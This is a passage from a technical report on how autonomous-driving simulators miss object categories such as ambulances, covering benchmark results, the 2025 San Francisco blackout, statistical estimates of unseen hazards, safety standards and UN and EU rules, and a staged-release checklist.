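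Developers then have to decide how often the ambulance appears. If it is as rare as on real roads, the policy gets little practice with it, so they may want to show it more often. This is safe if the policy can distinguish ambulances from vans, because the best action for each stays the same however common it is. If the policy can't distinguish them, extra ambulances teach it to pull over for both. In the earlier cost example, if one large white vehicle in 20 is an ambulance on a call during training, driving on has an expected cost of 5, against 1 for pulling over, so the policy learns to pull over every time. On real roads, where the share is two in a thousand, pulling over every time has five times the expected cost of never pulling over. If the policy can distinguish them only some of the time, developers can show ambulances 25 times as often as on real roads but give each ambulance encounter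 about a twenty-fifth of the weight in training.

Finally, the policy needs a reward or rule for yielding at the right time. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark of questions about traffic rules, includes a question based on the duty to yield to vehicles on emergency duty under China's Road Traffic Safety Law. The correct answer is to pull over immediately. One wrong answer is to keep driving and consider yielding only once the ambulance is within 5 meters. If the ambulance is gaining on the car at 10 meters per second, it would close that distance in half a second. A designer who rewards yielding only at such a short distance would train the policy to yield too late.

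The new rule also has to work with the old ones. The school bus recall showed that a correct rule can fail because another rule overrides it. A penalty for driving slowly, for instance, could make a car less likely to wait at the roadside.

### How well driving policies yield to emergency vehicles

Bench2Drive, a widely used set of driving tests in CARLA, contains 44 scenarios with five short routes each, according to *VECTOR-Drive* (2026). In one scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches quickly from behind, so a lack of emergency vehicles in the simulator cannot explain the low scores below.

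Bench2Drive reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction, and a driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for the driving score:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $\text{RC}_i$ the percentage of route $i$ that the policy completed, $m_i$ its number of infractions on that route, and $p_{ij}$ the penalty factor for infraction $j$. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for the route, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.70.

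Researchers also report scores for groups of routes that test the same ability. The next table compares the "Give Way" group with the traffic sign group. The first six rows come from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026), and the last two from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the CLAP-AD method.

| Policy | Give Way | Traffic signs |
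|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| VAD | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Orion | 30.0% | 69.2% |
| TCP-traj | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| DriveMoE | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| SimLingo | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| TFv6 | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| TFv6 with CLAP-AD | 50.0% | 96.8% |

The best of these policies obey nearly all traffic signs but fail about half of the Give Way routes. CLAP-AD scores the speeds a policy might choose, with separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. Adding it to UniAD and VAD produced the largest gains in the abilities that these scores cover, which supports the argument that a category needs its own rule or reward.

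*DriveMind* (2026) reports the highest Give Way score among these October 2026 papers. Its policy continually estimates what other road users intend to do, which raised its Give Way score from 30 to 70 percent. Its success rate across all routes was 54 percent.

The group score is a weaker measure of how a policy handles ambulances than its name suggests. Almost every published value is a multiple of ten, so the group probably has ten routes, five for each of two scenarios. If the emergency vehicle is one of the two, a policy could ignore it on every route and still score 50 percent. DriveMind's 70 percent would then mean that it yielded correctly on at least two of the five emergency routes.

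On the emergency routes alone, *SteerVLA* (2026) reports a driving score of 70 for SimLingo and 76 for its own policy. A policy that finishes a route with one 0.70 penalty scores 70 on it, so SimLingo's score is consistent with finishing all five routes with one such penalty on each. SteerVLA's is consistent with four penalised routes and one clean one, since $(4\times 70+100)/5=76$. If failing to yield carries the same 0.70 penalty as running a red light, SimLingo probably never yielded and SteerVLA probably yielded once.

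Both policies drive with a single front camera, so neither can see an ambulance behind it. Retraining them on more ambulances would not help, because the view ahead can be the same whether the vehicle behind is an ambulance or a van. At best, they could learn to react when drivers ahead pull aside.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes BevAD, a policy with cameras on all sides that yields to an emergency vehicle coming up from behind. It learned to do this only when trained on a larger dataset. The paper attributes earlier policies' failure to yield to a lack of all-round cameras or of training data. Its evidence is an illustrated example, not a success rate, but it suggests that a policy needs both inputs that show the emergency vehicle and enough such encounters to learn from.

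### Generating a wide variety of scenes

Building scenes by hand is slow, so many simulators have only a few. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, measured how this affects a robot arm that picks up a named object and places it on another. They took a policy pretrained on recordings of real robots and trained it further in three hand-built simulated scenes. The resulting policy succeeded 96.7 percent of the time in those scenes, but only 35 to 38 percent of the time in sets of scenes it had not seen.

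They then generated 100 scenes. GPT-4o, a language model, turned a task such as "put the pen in the pen holder" into a plan of objects and their positions, and a second program built the objects in 3D. The table shows the success rates of policies trained on different numbers of scenes. The last column gives results with objects from a different generator.

| Training scenes | Same scenes | New generated scenes | New scenes, other generator |
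|---|---|---|---|
| 3, built by hand | 96.7% | 36.5% | 38.4% |
| 1, generated | 94.3% | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| 3, generated | 88.7% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| 10, generated | 87.0% | 72.4% | 58.2% |
| 50, generated | 80.5% | 77.9% | 63.3% |

As the number of training scenes rose, policies succeeded less often in those scenes, partly because every policy had the same computing budget and so practised less in each one. They succeeded more often in new scenes, though most of that gain came by 25 to 50 training scenes. A high score in the training scenes is therefore poor evidence that a policy can cope with new ones.

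Policies trained on all 100 scenes succeeded 74.3 percent of the time in the three hand-built scenes, which they had never seen. Choi and colleagues also tested one of these policies on a real arm. It succeeded in 75 percent of 120 trials, up from 21.7 percent of 120 trials before the simulated training. Training had not included a screwdriver, but the arm placed one correctly in 5 of 10 attempts, compared with none before.

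But the arm grips a screwdriver and puts it down just as it does a pen, so the screwdriver is a new object but not a new category. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has the same restriction by design. It reconstructs a filmed scene and generates variants of its objects, layout and tasks. These variants raised average success on real robots by 17, 21 and 40 percent respectively. Each new object keeps the original's uses, so a mug may become a different mug but not something that the robot should leave alone.

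*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) distinguishes a new object of a familiar class, such as another bowl, from an object of a new class. The best trained policies succeeded about 61 percent of the time overall, and new classes were among their main weaknesses. Five policies ranked in the same order in the simulator as on a real arm, but their success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in the simulator. A designer could use such a simulator to choose between policies, but not to predict how often one will fail.

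### Who decides what to generate

Waymo (2026) announced a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, that produces camera images and laser readings of driving scenes. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex and a malfunctioning truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

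Engineers control it with text prompts, by arranging the road and its users, or by changing how the simulated car drives. A model that can depict an ambulance with its siren on may still never produce one if nobody asks for one. Waymo does not explain how its engineers choose what to request. In the robot studies, either a language model chose what to include based on a task description, or the simulation included whatever was in a filmed scene. Both methods can leave things out.

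Ordinary scenes can be more useful to request than striking ones. A car can avoid an elephant in the road without identifying the animal, but to respond correctly to a school bus with its stop arm out, it has to apply the right traffic rule. Developers would do better to draw their requests from traffic codes, flagged recordings and incident reports, then count what the model produced for each one. Waymo's model can also convert dashcam videos into simulations, so some scenes can be based on real events.

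A simulator's ability to generate a hazard does not ensure that the company's cars will handle it correctly. Waymo's February 2026 examples of generated scenes included a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. In April, one of its cars drove into a flooded road. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had trained or tested that car's software on generated floods, so the incident does not prove that the model failed.

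### Preparing for objects that nobody has named

In principle, a driving policy could avoid a hay bale without knowing what it is, if it had learned the general rule never to drive into space occupied by anything solid. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested whether current policies have learned this rule, using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one used a standard scenario and the other changed one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

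The success rates of seven trained policies fell by an average of 22.8 percent on the changed routes. The policies did especially badly when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, lost 69.5 percent of its combined score in those cases. TransFuser++, which has a laser sensor, detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive on at full speed. When the road was blocked by a wall, usually one printed with a picture of a road, the four best policies' scores fell from about 100 to 0.

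Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a hand-written planner to cover the new scenarios. It also received exact positions, and it completed 95.3 percent of the changed routes. The situations were therefore solvable, and detecting the obstacle was not always the problem. Developers can add a separate check that brakes for anything solid in the car's path, regardless of the object's label or the policy's plan. They still have to tune the check so that the car does not brake hard for a plastic bag, and it will not keep a car from entering a flood.

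The same pairs would be a good test of a newly added category. If developers run a route once with an ambulance and once with a van in its place, and keep everything else the same, the policy should yield only to the ambulance.

Training with unreliable sensor data can also prepare a robot for things the simulator lacks. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Depth sensors can register tall grass as solid ground, so a robot that relies on them may step on a surface that isn't there. Instead of simulating grass, the researchers corrupted the simulated measurements of the ground's height. The policy learned to rely on measurements from the robot's legs when they conflicted with the height measurements, and this also worked in vegetation and snow.

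This worked because grass, snow and a faulty sensor all call for the same response. General caution helps a car avoid hitting unknown objects, but adding sensor noise would not teach it a rule that applies only to one kind of object, such as pulling over for an ambulance.

### When the car stops or asks for help

A detector can also trigger a fallback, a simple action such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person for help. The fallback can only be as reliable as the detector, and novelty detectors miss new objects that look familiar and raise false alarms. A general vision-language model is not necessarily a better monitor. The most accurate of five such models tested by Zhu and colleagues correctly classified 70.48 percent of 105 videos as normal traffic, a near miss or a collision. But it identified no near misses or collisions, and its precision for normal traffic was also 70.48 percent,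 so it must have classified every video as normal.

Stopping is not always safe either, since a car that halts in front of an ambulance blocks it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks what a driverless car does while it waits for help. The standard definitions of driving automation require a highly automated car to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, and Smith wants a minimum standard for what counts as one. He suggests that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should receive a lower automation rating.

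Remote helpers add judgement that the car lacks, although they can be wrong, as the agent in the Austin school bus incident was. Their time is also limited, so remote help works well if only a few cars need it at any moment. But cars in a fleet run the same software, so an event that confuses one can confuse hundreds at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

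Dark traffic lights were already a category in Waymo's system. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, and that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. With so many lights out, these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

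A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose there are $N$ cars, each of which drives for $d$ minutes between questions, and $c$ agents, each of whom takes $s$ minutes per answer. The agents can answer at most $c/s$ questions a minute. If the cars ask faster than that, the average time from question to answer settles at

$$R = \frac{N s}{c} - d$$

An invented fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 agents, who each need one minute per answer. On a normal day, each car asks once in ten hours of driving. The agents then get fewer than two questions a minute and can answer 20, so hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each car asks after every 30 minutes of driving, but the agents need 50 minutes to answer one question from every car. Each car therefore waits $50-30=20$ minutes per question, including the answer, and 400 cars are standing still at any moment. If the unusual conditions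 double the time per answer, the wait rises to 70 minutes and 700 cars are standing still.

Real conditions can be worse than the model because stopped cars block others. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which meant agents might need to free particular cars first. He suggested other possible causes, including a loss of wireless communication and poor systems for sorting requests. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that there were too many requests, but it does not rule out poor sorting.

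Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This distinction affects the repair, because in the model the company can eliminate most of the wait by doubling the number of agents or halving the number of questions. Waymo chose to reduce the questions, at least in part, by notifying its cars of regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This shortens the queue but removes some of the human checks, so the company must be confident that the cars were usually right when they requested a check.

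At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet, according to SFCTA. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how large an event the system could handle. A company that relies on remote help should test it by simulating a day when every car requests help with the same thing and some cannot connect.

### Keeping the car away from the object

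Developers can also narrow the operating domain, so that the car no longer drives where or when it would meet the object. Waymo did this when it suspended freeway rides and kept its cars off roads likely to flood. During the blackout, it paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. Narrowing the domain can take effect immediately, whereas a software repair may take weeks or months.

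This works for objects that keep to predictable places or times. A car that stays off freeways won't encounter freeway construction closures, and school buses run at known hours. The Austin school district asked Waymo to avoid certain hours on school days. If these came to four hours a day, a round-the-clock service would lose 20 of its 168 weekly hours, or 12 percent, and probably a larger share of its trips because these are busy times.

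Ambulances can turn up anywhere, so a fixed boundary can't keep self-driving cars away from them, but temporary boundaries can help at emergency scenes. San Francisco officials told Waymo that they expect its cars to comply with emergency-scene geofences, which are areas on a digital map that the cars must avoid. Someone has to draw the boundary and send it in time, and cars already inside need a safe way out. In one case during the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city officials, which would be far too slow for setting up a geofence.

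A lower speed limit is a milder restriction that also helps with unknown objects. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 39 percent as much distance to brake from 25 mph as from 40 mph. Driving slower makes it easier to stop for an obstacle, but it does not train the car to yield.

Narrowing the domain also stops the fleet from recording the situations its developers need to study. A company that leaves the freeways should keep sending cars there with human drivers, or it will have little new evidence about closures when it wants to return.

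### Comparing the choices

If developers can name the missing category and describe the right response, they can add it to the simulator, which is the only one of the four choices that directly teaches the policy that response. Until they have tested the addition, they can narrow the car's operating domain so that it doesn't encounter these objects. Varied scenes and general caution are more useful for objects nobody has identified, as long as the car can already respond correctly, for example by stopping.

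| Choice | What developers must know about the object | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the category | What it looks and sounds like, how it behaves, how others react, how common it is and what the car should do | Modelling, retraining and sometimes new sensors | The policy cannot distinguish the object, or another rule overrides the right response |
| Generate varied scenes | Little for new shapes and layouts; enough to request it if it needs its own response | Computing time, and checks on what the generator produced | Nobody requests the object, or it appears without its rule |
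| Make the car cautious | Only that stopping, slowing down or asking for help is acceptable near it | False alarms, slower trips and enough staff for the worst day | The object looks familiar, stopping is the wrong response, or too many cars ask at once |
| Narrow the operating domain | Where and when it appears | Lost trips and lost recordings | The object turns up elsewhere, or the restriction comes too late |

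## Deciding whether the search has gone far enough

No search can prove that a simulator is complete, but a team can estimate how much it has missed by counting what it finds. The estimate requires reviewers to sort a log of encounters from randomly chosen driving by kind.

### How often something new will appear

In a hypothetical log of 100,000 encounters, 14 kinds of object appear exactly once, 6 appear exactly twice and the rest appear more often. The team wants to know the chance that the next encounter will involve a kind of object not in the log.

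It can find out by pretending that one of the logged encounters has not happened yet. It removes an encounter at random and checks whether the other 99,999 include the same kind. They fail to do so only if the removed encounter was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 14 encounters in 100,000. The chance that the next encounter is new is therefore about 14 in 100,000, or 1 in 7,100. In general, if $N$ is the number of encounters and $f_1$ the number of kinds seen exactly once,

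$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It requires no assumption about how many kinds exist.

A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would meet something not in the log about 7 times a day. This estimate is rough because $f_1$, the number of kinds seen once, is only 14. If $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, the usual 95 percent margin on $f_1$ is about $2\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}$, or 10 here, which gives a range of 2 to 12 such encounters a day.

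Seven encounters a day could come from a few kinds that each turn up often or from thousands that hardly ever do. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds, $f_0$:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{14^2}{2\times 6} \approx 16$$

Chao's formula is exact on average if all the rare kinds are equally rare. Suppose each has an expected count of $\lambda$ in a log of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, $\lambda f_0$ kinds should then appear once and $\lambda^2 f_0/2$ should appear twice, and putting these numbers into the formula gives $f_0$. But some kinds are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the log, so the true number is usually higher than the estimate. There is no upper limit, because any number of kinds could be too rare to have appeared yet.

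A team that has searched in two ways can also use the overlap to estimate how many categories are missing in total. Say a comparison of lists finds 40 missing categories, a search of recordings finds 30, and 20 of these were found by both. The search of recordings found half of the categories that the comparison found, so if the two searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the missing categories. That puts the total at about 60, of which the team has found 50. But the searches are rarely independent. Both tend to find conspicuous things such as ambulances, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

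### What a clean record can establish

Testers often want to draw a conclusion from the absence of failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ with one failure and $6.3/n$ with two.

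A car that handles 1,000 ambulance encounters without a mistake probably fails in fewer than 3 in 1,000. At the rate invented earlier, one encounter every 333 hours, that test would take 333,000 hours of driving. Rarer outcomes require far more driving. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support a rate below one per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's study *Driving to Safety*, whose abstract appears in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, likewise puts the requirement in the hundreds of millions of miles. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that standard testing can use most of its budget on uneventful runs.

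The team can also use the rule to check a finished search for omissions. It freezes its list of kinds, draws fresh encounters at random and counts those that don't fit the list. If 150,000 encounters contain nothing new, the rate of new-kind encounters is probably below 1 in 50,000, or less than one a day for the invented fleet. The fleet has that many encounters in three days, but reviewing them all, at the earlier figures of three minutes and $2 each, would cost $300,000. The check would also be premature here, since by the Good-Turing estimate a sample of that size would contain about 21 new-kind encounters.

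### When the counts mislead

These formulas assume that encounters are independent. The two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup in Phoenix would be logged as two encounters with a vehicle towed at an angle, although the fleet had met only one such truck. A single roadwork site might add hundreds. Such repeats hide rare kinds, because a kind met in only one event may be logged more than once and so no longer count as seen once. Reviewers should therefore group encounters by event. If grouping reduces the 100,000 encounters to 60,000 events and raises the number of kinds seen once to 19, the estimate becomes 1 in 3,200 events. The fleet would then meet a new kind about 9.5 times a day instead of 7.

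They also assume that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the log. A log made in Phoenix in July contains few school buses loading children and no snowploughs, so it is little guide to what a car will meet in Boston in January. A new software release does not change what is on the road, so the log remains useful. But the release can change how the car responds, so any run of trials without a failure has to start again.

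The estimate also depends on how finely reviewers sort. It is zero if they file every vehicle under "vehicle", because no kind then appears exactly once, while nearly everything is new if they treat each number plate as a separate kind. This report's definition of a category sets the right level, since it puts two things in different kinds only if they call for different responses. Reviewers also need more information than the policy has, because an ambulance stored as a van will never count as new.

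Finally, this estimate gives a van painted as a strawberry the same weight as an ambulance. The team can correct for this by counting only the kinds that the car mishandled. The argument about removing one encounter also holds for this smaller group. If the car mishandled 4 of the 14 kinds seen once, the chance of a new kind that it mishandles is about 4 in 100,000, or 2 a day for the fleet. The team could also, in principle, weight each kind by the harm it could cause, but one severe case among the 14 would then determine the result.

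### Whether rare surprises are too many to fix

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats its title question as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to own every card in a set. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes the procedure. A program draws scenario types at random until it has drawn each at least once, then repeats this many times to find how many samples would capture every type with a chosen level of confidence.

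If there were exactly 16 unseen kinds of object, all equally common, the invented fleet would need about 670,000 encounters, or 13 days of driving, for a 95 percent chance of meeting all of them. But the calculation needs the number of kinds as an input, so a team can use it to estimate how long to drive to see everything on its list, but not to find out whether the list is too short.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman argues that if rare surprises are numerous enough, developers may be unable to reach safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. He compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, one facing 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. The counts below of kinds seen once and kinds seen twice are not his but follow from his numbers.

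| After 1 billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0 | About 990 |
| Kinds seen exactly twice | About 0 | About 5 |
| Result of fixing every kind seen | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve the car by 1 percent. The two cars have identical records before testing, but the counts clearly distinguish them afterwards. For the car with 100,000 kinds, the Good-Turing estimate is that 99 percent of future surprises will be new, and Chao's formula gives about 98,000 unseen kinds, close to the true 99,000. A team can count how many of its surprises are repeats instead of deciding in advance whether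 Koopman is right about the road.

Many failures in the public record are repeats. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, entered flooded roads and drove into freeway closures more than once. This suggests that a good share of known failures are of kinds common enough to find and fix. But the evidence is biased, because common kinds of failure are also the most likely to come to the attention of a newspaper or regulator.

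One reply to Koopman is that a car needs far fewer responses than there are kinds of surprise. Thousands of different objects, including mattresses, hay bales and fallen wardrobes, require the same response, which is to avoid hitting them. Koopman partly agrees, since he expects it to help if developers generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. Generalising in this way does not help with an object that has its own rule, such as a school bus.

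Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare that most recorded driving contains almost no information about them. On this view, developers should concentrate training and testing on the rare events instead of collecting more ordinary miles. A simulator is well suited to this, but only for events it can represent.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman later proposes remote assistance, which he calls the unlikely hero, and adds that the industry has to get serious about how effective it is. A person can handle a surprise that no developer listed, but only if the car requests help.

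### What the industry standards require

ISO 21448, the international standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer has to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the simulator has no ambulances and the policy mishandles them, encounters with ambulances start in the unknown hazardous area. Once somebody notices the problem, it becomes a known hazard that the developer can fix.

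The four areas classify driving scenarios, not the contents of simulators, so a developer can work through them without listing what its simulator leaves out. Khan and Vijay, in *Validation of Safety of the Intended Functionality for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose using virtual simulation and synthetic scenarios for this work, with a speed-limit assistant as their example. Synthetic scenarios can reveal dangerous combinations that nobody had considered, but only combinations of things the simulator already contains.

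UL 4600 is useful for deciding whether a system is acceptable, as well as for auditing lists. It requires a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety, but sets no numerical pass mark. The developer also has to choose indicators that would reveal a false claim, and keep measuring them after release. For the claim that a car yields to ambulances, an indicator could be how often an ambulance has to drive around it. An assessor can reject a claim that rests on simulated tests if the developer has not argued that the simulator contains the objects the claim is about.

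In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for emphasising hazards that somebody has specifically identified. Driverless cars operate in an open world, where some hazards have not been identified by anyone. Koopman himself led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In another paper, Koopman and Widen argue that a good overall crash record is not sufficient either. Their other criteria include that the car must not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that has few crashes but repeatedly passes stopped school buses would fail both of these criteria.

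### UN and EU rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other is a global technical regulation that the United States helped to negotiate. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory is then expected to begin bringing some or all of it into national law, but can decline in writing.

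Both texts rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible.

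Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the most relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quotations are specific. The manufacturer must document how it finds and selects scenarios, and the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that they cover the operating domain. Simulation, track and road tests must together provide enough coverage to support the safety case, which is robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events.

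Coverage can be overstated when the list it is measured against is incomplete. A team that has tested all 50 kinds of object on its list reports 100 percent coverage, but if 16 more kinds exist, the true figure is 76 percent. None of the quoted paragraphs requires a list of what the simulator lacks. An assessor could still ask for one, because a manufacturer can hardly explain how road tests make up for gaps in its simulator without naming the gaps. The assessor could also cite the word "foreseeable" when asking about objects such as ambulances, which no manufacturer could call unforeseeable.

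The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes principles for judging the credibility of a virtual toolchain, the EU's term for a simulator and the programs around it. The principles cover what the toolchain is for, how well its results match real tests, and the manufacturer's assumptions and known limitations. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance has a similar annex, and the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has published technical guidance on assessing credibility.

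The statement of known limitations is the closest thing in these rules to a list of omissions, but it would include ambulances only if the manufacturer had noticed they were missing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's rule in March 2026 but did not change the credibility principles. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking. Testers must place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at several points, including behind a curve and on a ramp, and the car must stop for it. The manufacturer specifies that object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. This test suits a car park, where speeds stay below 30 km/h and stopping is nearly always right, but on a street it would miss everything that calls for a different response.

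WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed guidance on the UN rules from a research group at the University of Warwick, would add "dynamic element types" to a passage on safety cases that refers to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". The change would make a new kind of moving object a matter for the safety case. But under another proposal, on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor's variations on the manufacturer's tests should be compatible with the toolchain's limitations. Under a third, also on GlobalAutoRegs, virtual confirmatory tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

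It is reasonable to limit an assessor's requests to what a simulator can do, but this puts a request for an ambulance out of scope if the simulator has none. Assessors should treat such a refusal as a finding, record the missing category, and require the test on a track or a public road. Regulators are still working on related issues, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs about virtual testing in other UN rules.

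### An acceptance checklist

An assessor can ask for each item below without waiting for a rule that requires it. The last column gives the answers of a fictional team that wants to start a driverless service.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy the assessor | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the simulator contain? | A printout from the current version that rates each category's shape, sensor signals, behavior and rule separately | 60 categories, 9 of them with a shape only |
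| What does it lack? | A dated comparison with the traffic code of every place in the operating domain and with two outside lists, and a reasoned decision on each mismatch | 23 mismatches: 12 added, 8 outside the domain, 3 open |
| Can the policy tell the new category from its lookalikes? | Paired runs that differ only in the object, with real sensor recordings where possible | Yields to 97 of 100 ambulances and 4 of 100 vans |
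| Do any rules conflict? | Tests of each pair of categories with conflicting responses, on the current software | All 31 pairs passed, but on the previous release |
| How much remains unseen? | A random log grouped by event, with the kinds seen once and twice, sorted by people who watched the video | 14 seen once and 6 twice in 100,000 |
| Does the frozen list hold up? | Fresh random encounters, with a count of new kinds that the car mishandles | 2 in 50,000 |
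| What happens when many cars need help at once? | A simulated worst day, with the real number of remote staff | Not done |
| How does the car avoid what it cannot handle? | For each unrepaired category, a restriction on place, time or speed, and proof that the cars obey it | No freeways; no driving near schools at opening and closing times |
| Can outsiders report a failure? | A contact that police, fire crews and schools have tried, and the time from report to decision | Nine hours on average |
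| Who can stop the service? | Written conditions for a pause, and a named person with the authority to order one | Conditions written, nobody named |

The assessor should refuse this team for now. The team has to rerun the conflict tests, because a software release triggered Waymo's school bus fault. It also has to simulate the worst day, name the person who can stop the service, and either resolve the three open mismatches and nine incomplete categories or show that its restrictions cover them. These steps don't take long, but they won't remove the 2 new kinds that were mishandled in 50,000 encounters. Those limit how large the service should be at the start.

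### Letting new kinds set the pace of release

Suppose the team and its regulator agree to tolerate one mishandled new-kind encounter a week. That limit is a judgement about acceptable harm and can't be derived from statistics. With 2 such encounters in 50,000, the rule-of-three table gives an upper limit of 6.3 in 50,000, or 1 in 7,900. The fleet can therefore start with about 1,100 encounters a day, or 1,000 after rounding down.

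To double the size of the deployment, the team needs evidence that the rate is below 1 in 14,000. That takes 42,000 encounters without a new kind of object being mishandled, or 42 days at the current size. If one new kind is mishandled, the wait grows to 66 days. The team should fix the handling of that kind at once but keep it in the count, because it is still evidence of how many other kinds remain to be found.

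Growing the fleet in small steps is faster as well as safer. If nothing goes wrong, five doublings and a final smaller step take it from 1,000 to 50,000 encounters a day in about 243 days. A tenfold jump followed by a fivefold one takes 315 days, because a small fleet takes so long to collect the evidence needed to justify a large one. In a mailing-list post, *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) draws on Koopman's argument to warn that very rare events suddenly become visible with ten times as many vehicles.

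Based on the log, the car seems to mishandle a new kind of object about once in 25,000 encounters, so it will probably do so once or twice in 42,000. To keep to the schedule, the team has to lower that rate by searching further. Meanwhile, cars with human drivers can add encounters without exposing the public to the policy's mistakes, provided reviewers check what the policy would have done. The team should take a fresh sample for each new city, season or software release before expanding the fleet again. If a new kind of object puts someone in danger, the team should impose a restriction the same day.

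European law already caps registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year, although it lifted the cap for valet parking in 2026. This limits fleet sizes and therefore the damage from an unknown fault, but the cap does not change as evidence arrives.

The team can also use the pace to tell which of Koopman's two cars it has built. If new kinds of object that the car mishandles turn up less often after each round of repairs, the team can keep expanding the fleet. If they turn up as often as before and almost none are repeats, further repairs will hardly help, and the team should keep the fleet at its current size while it makes the car more cautious in general, adds remote help or narrows the operating domain.
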